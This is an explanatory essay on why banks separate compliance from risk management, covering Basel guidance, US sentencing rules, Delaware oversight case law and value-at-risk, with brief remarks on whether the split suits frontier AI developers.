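# Why banks separate compliance from risk management, and whether the split fits frontier AI

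## What compliance, risk management and internal audit do in a bank

Every large bank employs separate staff to check on the people who take deposits, make loans and trade in financial markets. Compliance staff advise on, monitor and test the bank's adherence to laws, rules, standards and codes. Risk management staff, who are independent of the business, identify, measure, limit and report the risks the bank takes. Internal auditors examine whether the bank's controls work, including those operated by compliance and risk management. Banking authorities call these three groups the control functions.

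Banks usually give compliance and risk management separate mandates and separate heads, even though both exist to keep the bank out of trouble. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable current AI models, face a similar choice about how to organise their own checks, but some of the hazards of their models aren't covered by any rule.

Suppose a bank plans to sell a new derivative to pension funds. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, in this case the long-term interest rate. A pension fund must pay pensions decades from now, and the lower the interest rate, the more money it must hold today to cover them. To pay €100 in twenty years, it needs about €46 now if money earns 4% a year (100 ÷ 1.04²⁰), and about €55 if it earns 3%. The new contract protects the fund by having the bank pay it when long-term rates fall. In return, the fund pays the bank when they rise.

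Before a bank sells a client a financial contract, compliance officers ask whether the law allows the sale and whether the contract suits the client. Risk managers ask how much the bank could lose and whether that amount is acceptable. Internal auditors later check whether both did their work.

On this description, compliance officers check whether conduct follows a rule, while risk managers judge how much danger the bank faces. Somebody also has to decide how much danger the expected profit justifies. This is a simplification. No statute lists the pension funds that the contract would suit, so the compliance officer has to use judgment. Risk managers spend much of their time checking whether traders have stayed within numerical limits, which is close to rule-checking.

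### Supervisors and the Basel Committee

A bank supervisor is a public authority that examines banks and can order them to change their practices. It is the central bank in some countries and a separate agency in others, such as Poland. Supervisors examine a bank's governance as well as its accounts. The Financial Stability Institute (FSI) helps supervisors apply international standards. Its summary *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023) lists supervisory tasks such as comprehensive evaluations of a bank's governance, regular contact with its board and senior managers, and demands for remedial action where necessary.

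Much of the common vocabulary of these authorities comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The Committee is a forum of central banks and supervisors, with 45 members from 28 jurisdictions according to *International organizations*, a web page by the Polish supervisor, KNF. It decides by consensus, and its secretariat is at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. It has no power over any bank. Under its *Charter*, its decisions "do not have legal force", and it relies on its members to implement them in their own jurisdictions.

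The Basel Committee's main texts on compliance and risk governance are guidelines, which carry less weight than its standards. Members commit to writing the standards into domestic law by a set date, and the Committee reviews whether they have done so. Guidelines add detail to the standards. The Committee encourages members and their banks to adopt them in full, but its reviews do not cover them, as the *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* page explains. It wrote the guidelines mainly for large, internationally active banks, and smaller banks may apply them in proportion to their size and complexity.

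A guideline therefore reaches a bank through the bank's own supervisor. The Bank of Mauritius' *Guideline on Compliance Risk Management and Governance Framework*, for example, repeats the Committee's definition of control functions almost word for word. A bank in Mauritius that neglects its compliance function answers to the Bank of Mauritius, since the Committee has no power to act against it.

The Basel Committee set out most of its thinking on the control functions in two papers, *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005) and *Corporate governance principles for banks* (July 2015). In February 2026 it proposed merging these and dozens of other documents into a single set, *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices*. The draft cut the volume of guidance by about three quarters and added no new expectations, so its chapters on governance and compliance are in substance shorter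 versions of the older papers. The Committee conceded that some draft chapters might not match the current views of all its members. The Bank of Japan announced the final version in a notice in November 2026.

### The three lines model

In its draft chapter *Corporate governance* (2026), the Basel Committee expects a bank to divide responsibility for risk among three groups of staff, which it calls three lines of defence. The business units are the first line. They take the risks and remain accountable for managing them. For the pension-fund contract, the first line consists of the trading desk that designs and prices it and the sales staff who offer it to clients. The Committee wants business managers to assess risks critically themselves, and not to rely only on surveillance by others, such as the risk department.

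Risk management and compliance make up the second line. Risk managers look across the whole bank, whereas a trading desk sees mainly its own positions. Five desks may each hold a modest position that loses money when interest rates fall, and only someone who adds the positions together will notice that the bank has made one large bet. In a large bank, a chief risk officer (CRO) heads risk management. The tasks the Basel Committee gives this function include spotting new risks, measuring exposures, running a warning system for breaches of limits and, when necessary, challenging business decisions that create material risk. Risk management staff should take no part in earning revenue.

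Compliance officers, also in the second line, work from laws and other norms. The Basel Committee's draft chapter *Compliance functions* (2026) covers legislation, supervisors' rules, market conventions, industry codes of practice and the bank's own code of conduct. These norms typically deal with conflicts of interest, fair treatment of customers, the suitability of advice and the prevention of money laundering. Compliance officers advise senior management on the norms, train staff, answer their questions and test whether the bank follows them. They focus on compliance risk, the risk of sanctions, financial loss or reputational harm from failing to follow applicable laws, rules, standards and codes.

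Internal audit is the third line. Auditors report to the board of directors or its audit committee, and they may read any record in the bank, including the minutes of decision-making bodies. They do not design or run the controls they examine. They must periodically assess how effective the risk management and compliance functions are. The Committee wants compliance and audit to be separate departments so that auditors do not have to assess compliance tests they ran themselves.

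The model is also meant for use outside banking. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, set it out in a 2013 paper as the "three lines of defense". In July 2020 it replaced that paper with the Three Lines Model, which it presented as applicable to organisations of any size or complexity (IIA, 2020). According to the Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020), the word "defence" was dropped because it suggested controlling and avoiding risk, whereas the lines exist to create value as well as to protect it. This reasoning has some merit, since a bank that avoided all risk would make no loans. The Basel Committee has nevertheless kept the older name.

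The boundaries between the lines are less firm than the numbering implies. Zack, in *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*, praised the 2020 text for stating that the distinction can be blurry. The IIA's first line includes support staff such as human resources and IT, according to the Chartered IIA's *New lines*, while the Basel text mentions only business units. Larger banks may also place some compliance officers, who belong to the second line, inside first-line business units, where they may report to the unit's own managers. The Basel Committee accepts this if the officers also report to the head of compliance, the senior person who coordinates the work.

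### Rules, risk appetite and risk limits

For a compliance officer, a rule is a statement of what the bank must or must not do that somebody can check a particular act against. A legislature, a supervisor or the bank itself may have written it. Some rules are precise (a bank needs a licence to sell a given product) and others are open to interpretation (a bank must treat its customers fairly).

Risk managers start from the bank's risk appetite, which is the amount and types of risk it decides in advance to accept in pursuit of its business plan. The board sets the appetite with senior management and the CRO and records it in a written statement. It must fall within the bank's risk capacity, the most risk the bank could bear given its capital, its ability to manage risk and regulatory constraints. Risk limits divide the total appetite among the bank's desks, subsidiaries and categories of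 risk. Each limit is a number, such as a maximum loss estimate, that a business unit may not exceed without approval.

Suppose a bank could lose €2 billion before its capital fell below the minimum its supervisor requires. That is roughly its risk capacity. The board does not want to lose more than €600 million even in a very bad year, so that is its risk appetite. The CRO then turns the €600 million into limits. For example, the desk that trades interest rates may not hold positions that would lose more than €50 million if long-term rates fell by one percentage point.

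Once such a limit exists, it works much like a rule. A desk is either above €50 million or below it, and the Committee expects a bank to decide in advance what happens after a breach, including discipline for excessive risk-taking and notice to the board. But the bank sets the limit itself. It could have chosen €40 million or €70 million, and it can choose again next year, whereas it cannot choose what the law on money laundering requires.

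The Basel Committee wants a bank's statement of risk appetite to contain numbers as well as written statements about reputation, conduct, money laundering and unethical practices. The risk manager's main document therefore covers the compliance officer's subjects too.

### The pension-fund contract from proposal to audit

The trading desk now proposes to sell its contract to ten pension funds. The Committee expects banks to have an approval process for new products. If a bank has a new products committee, compliance staff should sit on it. The risk management function should give its view of the risks whether or not there is a committee. The process should check whether each department has the tools and expertise to handle the product. If the bank cannot yet manage the risks properly, it should delay the launch.

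The compliance officers first check whether the bank holds the right licence and whether the laws that govern the funds let them enter into derivatives. These questions have fairly definite answers. Suitability is harder to judge. When interest rates rise, a fund will owe the bank money, possibly at short notice, and a fund that has put most of its assets into property may have to sell at a bad price to pay. The officers conclude that the contract suits eight of the ten funds and that the other two hold too little cash. An equally competent officer might have objected to three. The Basel Committee asks banks to observe "the spirit as well as the letter of the law", which takes more than following a checklist. Officers also need judgment to choose what to examine, because the Committee wants the compliance programme to concentrate on the areas of greatest risk.

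The risk managers calculate how much the bank would lose if long-term rates fell by one percentage point. Each contract would lose €4 million, so eight would lose €32 million. The desk's existing positions would lose another €20 million, bringing the total to €52 million, which is above the €50 million limit. The desk could drop another client. It could also hedge by buying an offsetting contract from another bank that would pay it €2 million if rates fell by a point. Or it could ask for an exception, which the risk managers would have to report to the board and then monitor.

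The two objections are independent. The contract would be unsuitable for the two funds with little cash even if the desk had €100 million of room under its limit. The eight remaining sales are legal and suit the clients, but together they still put the desk €2 million over its limit. A bank that asked only one of the two questions would have missed one of these problems.

Both departments sometimes look at the same fact. A fund's shortage of cash matters to the compliance officer because the contract may harm the client, and to the risk manager because the bank loses money if the fund cannot pay. A sharp rise in rates would put several funds in that position at once. The calculation above omits this danger because it considers only a fall in rates. Any single measure has gaps of this kind, which is partly why the Basel Committee asks banks to supplement their measurements with qualitative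 analysis and with stress tests that estimate losses under a range of adverse circumstances.

If the desk buys the hedge and sells to the eight funds, the traders manage the position day to day. The risk managers check it against the limit and compare their earlier estimates with actual results. The compliance officers test a sample of the sales files and watch for signs of trouble, such as a rise in complaints.

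A year later the internal auditors review how the decision was made, without judging again whether the sale was a good idea. They read the minutes of the new products committee, check that the compliance officers had the funds' cash figures when they gave their opinion, and recalculate the loss estimate to see whether it included every contract. They may report a failure because the risk managers left out two contracts, even if interest rates have risen and the bank has made money on the sale. They may also find nothing wrong after rates have fallen by a full point and the desk has lost €50 million, since the bank had agreed in advance to put that amount at risk.

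## Compliance as a legal defence and a duty of directors

Banks adopted compliance programmes under legal pressure. In the United States, regulators first ordered them to set up programmes against money laundering. Federal sentencing rules then allowed smaller fines for companies of any kind that had a compliance programme. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, warned directors that they could be personally liable for damages if they made no attempt to create one. The same courts have been far less willing to hold directors liable for misjudging business risk.

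### The 1987 rule on money-laundering controls

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires American banks to report large cash transactions to the Treasury, so that investigators can trace criminal money. In January 1987 five federal agencies told the institutions they regulated how to organise this work, as Zagaris reported in *Procedures for Bank Secrecy Act Compliance Are Published* (1987).

One of the five was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. Its letter to bank chief executives, *Guidelines for Monitoring Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1987), explained the rule. By 27 April each bank needed a written programme with internal controls, independent testing, staff training and a named person to coordinate and monitor day-to-day compliance. The FDIC wanted that person to be a senior official. The letter also described how a tester could take a sample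 of large cash transactions, check whether the bank had reported them, and promptly tell the board about any apparent violation.

After the 1987 rule, a bank could break the law by failing to appoint the required officer or run the required tests, even if it handled no criminal money. But the rule covered only a bank's duties under one statute.

### The fine discount in the Sentencing Guidelines

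Under federal criminal law, a company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit in their work, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *1994 Guideline Manual* states at the start of its chapter on organisations. A court can therefore convict a bank even if it has an excellent compliance programme. The programme is a defence only in the sense that it can reduce the fine.

The Commission, a federal agency that writes sentencing guidelines for judges, introduced this discount in November 1991. Since 2005 judges have been free to depart from the guidelines, but they still start from them. The judge first sets a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table based on the seriousness of the offence, the company's gain, and the loss it caused deliberately or recklessly.

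The judge then works out how blameworthy the company is. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Score* (2013), every company starts with 5 points. It gains up to 5 more if senior managers took part in the offence or tolerated it, with the largest additions for the largest companies. Past offences and obstruction of justice also add points. An effective compliance programme subtracts 3 points. A company that promptly reports the offence, cooperates and accepts responsibility loses 5 points, and one that only cooperates and accepts responsibility loses 2. Each score has two multipliers, which set the lowest and highest fine in the range.

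For a base fine of $10 million, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Company's situation | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective programme | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $10m to $20m |
| Effective programme | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4m to $8m |
| No effective programme, but cooperates and accepts responsibility | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0.6 to 1.2 | $6m to $12m |
| Effective programme, cooperates and accepts responsibility | 5 − 3 − 2 = 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5m to $2m |
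| No effective programme, but also reports the offence promptly | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5m to $2m |
| 5,000 or more employees, senior managers took part | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2.0 to 4.0 | $20m to $40m |

On its own, the programme cuts the minimum fine by $6 million and the maximum by $12 million. A company that promptly reports itself reaches the lowest range with or without a programme, but without one it may not discover the offence in time to report it. Most convicted companies get some credit for their behaviour after the offence. In fiscal 2008, 77 of the 95 organisations in one table of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Organizations Sentenced Under Chapter Eight* had reported the offence, cooperated or accepted responsibility.

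The company in the last row normally cannot claim the programme discount. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Determining the Fine* (2005) describes crime by the professional managers of a large organisation as increasingly a breach of trust. In 2010 the Commission added a narrow exception for companies whose own programme caught the offence and whose compliance officers report directly to the board. The discount therefore mainly helps a company whose junior employees broke the law despite its efforts.

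The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) requires an effective compliance programme to have written standards, training, and monitoring and auditing to detect crime. The board must understand the programme and oversee it. A senior manager must take overall responsibility, and the people who run it day to day need adequate resources, authority and direct access to the board. The company should keep people with a history of illegal conduct out of positions of authority. Employees must be able to report suspicions anonymously or confidentially without fear of retaliation. The company must back the programme with incentives and discipline, and respond when it finds an offence. Failure to prevent one crime does not by itself make the programme ineffective.

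Several of these requirements date from 2004. Until then, the definition was in a commentary note and described a programme to prevent and detect violations of law. That year, the U.S. Sentencing Commission moved it into its own guideline, specified the board's role and asked companies to promote an ethical culture as well. The Commission explained at the time that it expected the changes to help companies obey all applicable laws, not only the criminal law. It also told companies to assess periodically which crimes they were most at risk of committing and to adjust the programme accordingly. From then on, a compliance officer had to estimate how likely and how serious an offence would be, which is much closer to a risk manager's work than checking conduct against a list.

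### Caremark and the directors' duty

When a company is fined, its shareholders bear the cost. If they blame the directors, they can bring a derivative suit, a claim against the directors on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. A shareholder must normally ask the board to sue first, or show with specific facts that most directors could not consider the request impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. Oversight cases are usually won or lost at this early stage, when the court assumes that the shareholder's factual allegations are true. A ruling that lets a case continue is therefore not a finding that the directors did anything wrong.

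Employees of the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers had broken competition law, and shareholders argued that the directors should have known. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to install "a corporate system of espionage".

The modern duty comes from a case about Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after federal investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued, and Chancellor William Allen had to decide whether to approve a settlement. He wrote in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has an adequate reporting system, one that gives them timely and accurate information about its legal compliance and business performance.

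One of Allen's reasons was the 1991 Sentencing Guidelines. He argued that a rational director would take account of the heavier fines and the discount. Federal sentencing policy thus helped create a duty in state company law.

Allen made liability hard to establish. Shareholders would have to show a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as making no real attempt to set up a reporting system. Lawyers had advised Caremark's directors that the company's contracts with doctors were lawful, though open to challenge. The company had an internal audit plan, an ethics manual and a confidential hotline. Its chief financial officer also served as compliance officer, and Allen did not object. He called the claims extremely weak and approved a settlement that consisted mainly of promises to supervise better.

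### Stone v. Ritter: a failed programme protects the directors

Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty to a bank. Two men had used accounts at a Tennessee branch of AmSouth to run a Ponzi scheme. In 2000 at least one employee suspected illegal activity, but the bank missed the deadline for filing the suspicious activity reports that the Bank Secrecy Act requires. AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties in 2004. The Treasury's financial crimes bureau found that the board and management had not adequately overseen the bank's compliance programme.

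In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the court adopted Allen's standard and divided it in two. Under the test that Holland set out, directors can be liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In both cases they must have known that they were not doing their duty. Holland classed such conduct as disloyalty. A Delaware company may adopt a clause that frees its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

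AmSouth's directors won largely on evidence about the bank's compliance department. KPMG, which the bank had hired as a consultant under a regulators' order, reported that the bank had had a Bank Secrecy Act officer, a post required by the 1987 rule, since 1998. The officer led a department of nineteen professionals and had presented to the board in each of the previous five years. A board committee reviewed the programme every quarter.

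The programme whose failures cost the bank $50 million therefore protected its directors from having to pay any of it. The regulators asked whether the programme worked, but the court asked whether the directors had honestly tried, so a board can evidently satisfy its duty even when its programme fails.

### The duty since 2019

The standard still has some force. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died in 2015. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived a suit against Blue Bell's directors. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular process for discussing it and no protocol for receiving reports about it, according to *Delaware Supreme Court En Banc Reverses Delaware Court of Chancery’s Dismissal*, by the plaintiff's lawyers, Chimicles Schwartz Kriner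 & Donaldson-Smith. Managers had food-safety procedures, but these did not show that the board had made any effort to oversee the company's central legal risk.

In 2023 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior employees who run a company, though normally only within their own field. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused its head of human resources of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. On the court's reasoning, a head of compliance could be personally liable for knowingly ignoring signs of illegality. In 2026 the court let claims over alleged sexual assaults proceed against directors and senior officers of eXp World Holdings (Akin, 2026). It discussed the McDonald's decision again in that ruling, according to Mondaq's *Court of Chancery Opens the Door for Expanded Caremark Liability*.

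Two rulings from September 2025 illustrate the two halves of the test. Teligent, a bankrupt drug company, allegedly had almost no board-level system for overseeing compliance with drug regulation. The judge thought this was about as close to an utter failure as it gets, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Another Caremark Claim to Proceed Beyond Motion*. In the other case, Regions, a bank, had paid $191 million to settle a regulator's case over illegal overdraft fees. Its board had allegedly received warnings, including a whistleblower's complaint, and the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) let the claim proceed because the directors may have ignored those warnings.

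A report from the compliance department can thus help a director, as evidence that a reporting system exists, or harm one, by making it harder to plead ignorance. Regions' board had hired a law firm to investigate, but a commentary in the National Law Review pointed out that directors who take some action can still face a claim of bad faith.

Most such claims remain hard to win. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against Boeing's directors and officers over the panel that blew off one of the company's aircraft in January 2024. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon observed in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) that shareholders struggle to plead bad faith even after an event that makes headlines. In February 2026 the Blue Bell suit became the first oversight claim to reach trial. When the trial ended in March, an analysis in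 Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) rated a win for the directors highly probable, although testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court.

### Citigroup and the line between illegality and business risk

All these cases began with an actual or alleged breach of law. In 2007 Citigroup began to lose billions of dollars on securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. It had about $55 billion at stake. Shareholders argued that the directors had ignored years of warnings, such as falling house prices, rising foreclosures and the bankruptcies of mortgage lenders. But they did not identify any illegal conduct that had caused the losses.

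Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). Citigroup's board had an audit and risk management committee, which met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007, and the shareholders accepted that the bank had procedures to monitor risk. The warnings were mostly public news about the market. He considered them at most a sign that the directors had made bad business decisions. Directors must make sure they would hear of fraud or crime inside the company, but he would not hold them liable for failing "to predict the future and to properly evaluate business risk".

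Chandler gave two main reasons. A bank earns its profits by taking risks, so deciding how much risk to accept is the core of its directors' work. And a judge who knows that a decision ended in disaster cannot easily tell whether it was foolish or merely unlucky. Chandler cited research on hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an outcome was. He also quoted the law professor Stephen Bainbridge, who warned that managers would avoid risks if courts punished them for bad results. In a footnote, Chandler added that directors who had foreseen the collapse could have made large gains by betting on it, and asked whether they would also be liable for failing to do that.

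Mark Gentile and Joseph Christensen, two Delaware lawyers, found the result in *In re Citigroup* (2009) odd. They said Chandler had acknowledged for the first time that directors have a duty to oversee business risk, but had then made that duty extraordinarily difficult to enforce. *Caremark* partly supports their criticism, because Allen wanted the reporting system to cover business performance as well as compliance. However, when he turned to liability, he mentioned only losses from breaches of the law.

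Hindsight is also a weaker objection when the claim is about whether a board received information. A court can determine whether directors ever received an estimate of possible mortgage losses without deciding what the estimate should have been. Chandler's opinion allows for such claims, because he accepted that shareholders might succeed "under some set of facts". Those facts might exist at a bank whose directors knowingly had no system for reporting risk, but Citigroup had such a system.

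The distinction is easier to defend when directors have a system and ignore its warnings. If the head of compliance reports that a product is illegal, the board knows it must stop selling the product. If the board learns that house prices are falling, it still has to decide whether to sell the bank's mortgages, hold them or buy more at the lower price. Some warnings about risk are more definite. Suppose a trading desk keeps exceeding its €50 million limit, and the board reads every report but does nothing. This looks much like ignoring a breach of law, except that the board could have raised the limit.

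The line also affects companies whose products may do serious damage without breaking any law. On Chandler's reasoning, directors' failure to foresee such damage would usually count as misjudged business risk. Delaware's courts have not yet decided how far this holds for artificial intelligence. As of May 2026, none had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026).

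### When one loss has both causes

Regions' overdraft fees were both a business choice and, according to the regulator, illegal. Bloomberg Law's *Regions Financial Directors Must Face $191 Million Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the bank's leaders allegedly condoned the practices while they looked for revenue to replace the fees. Delaware law lets a board decide how much money to put at risk, but it does not let a board knowingly break the law because the profit exceeds the likely fine. If the directors knew that the fees were illegal, they could not defend them as an ordinary trade-off between risk and return, of the kind that Chandler protected. The $191 million was also the direct cost of the alleged illegality, so the court did not have to separate it from a market loss.

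A loss on the pension-fund contract would be harder to divide. Suppose the bank is a Delaware company and sells the contract to all ten funds, including the two that hold too little cash. Suppose also that those two sales break the law on suitability. Interest rates then rise sharply. The two funds fail to pay €15 million they owe the bank, and three others fail to pay €20 million. The supervisor fines the bank €10 million for the unsuitable sales, which brings the total loss to €45 million.

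If the directors knew that the two sales were illegal and let them go ahead, the shareholders have a good claim for the €10 million fine. They could also argue for the €15 million, since the bank would not have been exposed to those two funds if it had obeyed the law. The directors would reply that rising interest rates caused that part of the loss. The remaining €20 million came from lawful sales, and under Citigroup the shareholders would probably recover none of it, even if the board had badly underestimated the danger.

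What the directors knew might depend on who told them that two of the funds were short of cash. If they heard it only from the risk managers, as a danger to the bank's money, they can say that they knowingly accepted a business risk. They can't use that defence if a compliance officer also told them that the sales would break the law.

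## Risk as a quantity: value-at-risk and the chief risk officer

Banks set up compliance departments under pressure from statutes, sentencing rules and courts, while risk management departments grew out of a practical problem on the trading floor. By the 1980s a large bank held so many kinds of position that nobody could say how much it might lose on all of them together. Analysts at a few American banks found ways to express that risk as a sum of money, and the staff who calculated it gained a say in what traders could do. Supervisors later wrote the practice into their rules.

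### One number for every desk

In the late 1970s Bankers Trust, a New York bank, began to judge its businesses by their risk-adjusted return on capital (RAROC). This is a business's profit divided by the capital the bank needs to cover that business's possible losses. Suppose a lending unit and a currency desk each earn $10 million a year, but the lending unit needs $50 million of capital and the currency desk needs $200 million. The lending unit's return is 20% and the currency desk's is 5%. Bankers Trust eventually used the measure to plan strategy, allocate capital and set bonuses.

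Trading desks lacked a common measure of this kind. Exchange rates, oil prices and interest rates had all become more volatile in the 1970s, and new derivatives let a single trader multiply the bank's exposure with a phone call. Each desk measured its risk in its own way. Holton (2002) pointed out in *History of Value-at-Risk* that a bank cannot add together an oil desk's sensitivity to the price of crude and another desk's sensitivity to the yen.

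In 1986 Kenneth Garbade of Bankers Trust described a way to estimate the loss that a bond portfolio would exceed only 1% of the time. He combined each bond's sensitivity to interest rates with data on how different rates move together. His papers went to the bank's clients and attracted little notice. In the late 1980s J.P. Morgan built a system for the whole firm. Its trading units e-mailed daily reports of how sensitive their positions were to several hundred market prices and rates, and the system combined these into one figure. From 1990 that figure appeared in a report for the 4:15 p.m. treasury meeting, and the report then went to the chairman, Dennis Weatherstone. The bank also replaced its cumbersome limits on position size with limits on the new measure, value-at-risk (VaR).

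Regulators had some part in this history. In 1980 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities firms, required them to hold enough capital to cover 30 days of market losses with 95% confidence. Holton considers this a rudimentary form of VaR, and firms adapted it for their own use. But the SEC prescribed an amount of capital, whereas the 1987 rule on money laundering required banks to appoint an officer and run a programme.

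### How to calculate value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that, with a set probability, a portfolio will not exceed over a set period. Let L be the loss over the period, with a profit counted as a negative loss, and let α be the probability, called the confidence level. VaR is the smallest amount ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α. At 99% confidence, the chance of a loss larger than VaR is at most 1%.

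The simplest method assumes that returns follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero. The formula is then

VaR = V × σ × z

where V is the value of the portfolio, σ is the standard deviation of its return (a measure of how widely the return varies) and z depends on the confidence level. For 99%, z is 2.33. A $100 million portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 1% therefore has a one-day VaR of $100 million × 0.01 × 2.33 = $2.33 million. It should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred.

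To estimate VaR over a longer period, analysts often multiply the one-day VaR by the square root of the number of days, which is correct if each day's return is independent of the last. The ten-day VaR of this portfolio is $2.33 million × √10, or about $7.4 million.

A bank can use the same mathematics to combine the VaRs of different desks. If two desks each have a VaR of $2.33 million and their results are unrelated, their combined VaR is √(2.33² + 2.33²), or $3.3 million. If the desks always gain and lose together, it is $4.66 million. The total depends heavily on the estimated correlation, and correlations tend to rise in a crisis.

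Banks can also estimate losses without assuming that price changes follow a bell curve. In historical simulation, they apply the price changes of several hundred past days to today's portfolio and find the loss that it would have exceeded on only 1% of those days. In Monte Carlo simulation, a computer generates thousands of possible price changes from a statistical model.

### What the measure leaves out

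The $2.33 million in the example is a threshold, and losses beyond it could be any size. Suppose a desk sells insurance against market crashes. It earns $300,000 on an ordinary day and loses $50 million on one day in 200. The chance of the large loss is 0.5%, less than the 1% that a 99% VaR leaves out, so the desk's VaR is negative. A trader could build up this position without breaching any VaR limit.

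An alternative measure, expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. It is about $2.7 million for the $100 million portfolio and about $25 million for the insurance desk. The Basel Committee later replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its capital rules for market risk. *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, lists better coverage of "tail risks" (rare, extreme losses) among the aims of that revision.

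VaR also misses events that are absent from the data. Before 1997 the Thai authorities held the baht almost steady against other currencies, so its measured volatility was only 2–3%. A model based on those figures would have shown little danger just before the devaluation. GlobalCapital's *VAR* argued that banks should have set limits that allowed for a devaluation, because Mexico had recently devalued the peso. But someone first had to judge whether Mexico's experience was relevant to Thailand, and could not do so from the baht data alone.

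Even the calculation is less objective than it looks. Holton describes a 1997 test in which Marshall and Siegel gave software vendors the same portfolios, data and method. Their results still differed by about 1% for simple currency contracts and by 21% for interest rate swaps (standard deviation divided by the median). A bank can also lower its value-at-risk figure by changing its model.

The trader Nassim Taleb complained that VaR let people with no experience of market risk express opinions about it. Holton suspected that some of the criticism came from traders who resented independent oversight. Taleb was right that a crude number can give false confidence. But risk officers have to be able to question traders who know the market better than they do, and a VaR limit gave them a way to do so.

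### From the Group of Thirty to Barings

In January 1992 Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warned bankers that their senior managers had to understand derivatives as well as their traders did. Paul Volcker chaired the Group of Thirty, a private body of senior financiers, regulators and academics. That summer he asked Weatherstone to lead a study of the industry.

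The Group's report, published in July 1993, advised dealers to value their positions at market prices every day, measure risk with VaR and stress tests, and set up risk management functions independent of trading. Only four of its 24 recommendations concerned regulators, according to American Banker's *Rise in derivatives poses no fundamental risks to market, study says*. Volcker wrote in the foreword that the study had deliberately stayed mostly out of the regulators' domain.

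A week later, David Mullins, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, endorsed many of the recommendations and warned that regulators would probably write their own rules if firms ignored them (American Banker, *Market must curb derivatives' risks, a regulator warns, or government will*). The independent risk function thus began as the industry's own proposal, but under the threat of regulation.

At the time, only 30% of the 80 dealers surveyed for the Group used VaR to support their risk limits. J.P. Morgan helped spread the method. Clients who saw its system at a conference in 1993 asked to buy it, and in October 1994 the bank published its method and daily market data for free as RiskMetrics. Holton thinks the technique was less sophisticated than Garbade's and that its main contribution was publicity.

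In February 1995 the British bank Barings collapsed because Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had lost £827 million, twice the bank's capital, according to *2020 hindsight* (2020), an article on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. Managers had left Leeson to monitor his own trading. Internal auditors discovered this and ordered it to stop. The Singapore office falsely replied that it had, and nobody checked. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that the unauthorised trading went undetected by managers, auditors and supervisors for more than two years.

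VaR would not have helped, because a model based on Leeson's reports would have shown very little risk. He reported futures positions that seemed to offset each other on different exchanges and kept the real ones in an error account, as the case study *Not Just One Man* describes. A clerk outside his control who compared his reports with the exchanges' records would probably have helped more than a better model.

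### The 1996 amendment

In April 1993, before the Barings collapse, the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for a capital requirement for market risk. Banks objected that their own models were better, partly because the formula gave no credit for diversification. The Committee accepted the idea of internal models in April 1995 and adopted it in January 1996 as an amendment to its capital accord. Supervisors had until the end of 1997 to put the amendment into effect.

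A bank could use its own model only with its supervisor's approval, which depended on how the bank organised its staff. The Committee's text, published by the BIS, calls for an independent risk control unit that designs and runs the risk management system. The unit must be separate from trading and report directly to senior management. Every day it compares the bank's exposures with its trading limits, and its reports must go to managers with enough authority to cut a trader's positions. Internal auditors review both the unit and the traders. In *Bulletin 1996-49* (1996), the OCC, which regulates national banks in the United States, told those banks about the same independence requirement.

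The amendment turned what the Group of Thirty had recommended into a condition for using a model, although a bank could still choose the standard formula instead.

The capital requirement was the higher of the previous day's ten-day VaR and at least three times its average over the past 60 trading days. If the VaR of the $100 million portfolio stayed at $7.4 million, the bank would need about $22 million in capital. Many banks thought the multiplier of three was too high. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) responded by listing weaknesses in the models. Extreme price movements are more common than the bell curve implies, volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. The models also usually ignore trading within the day and simplify the value of options. The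 multiplier reflected a judgment about how far to trust the models' results, and the Committee considered three "appropriate and reasonable".

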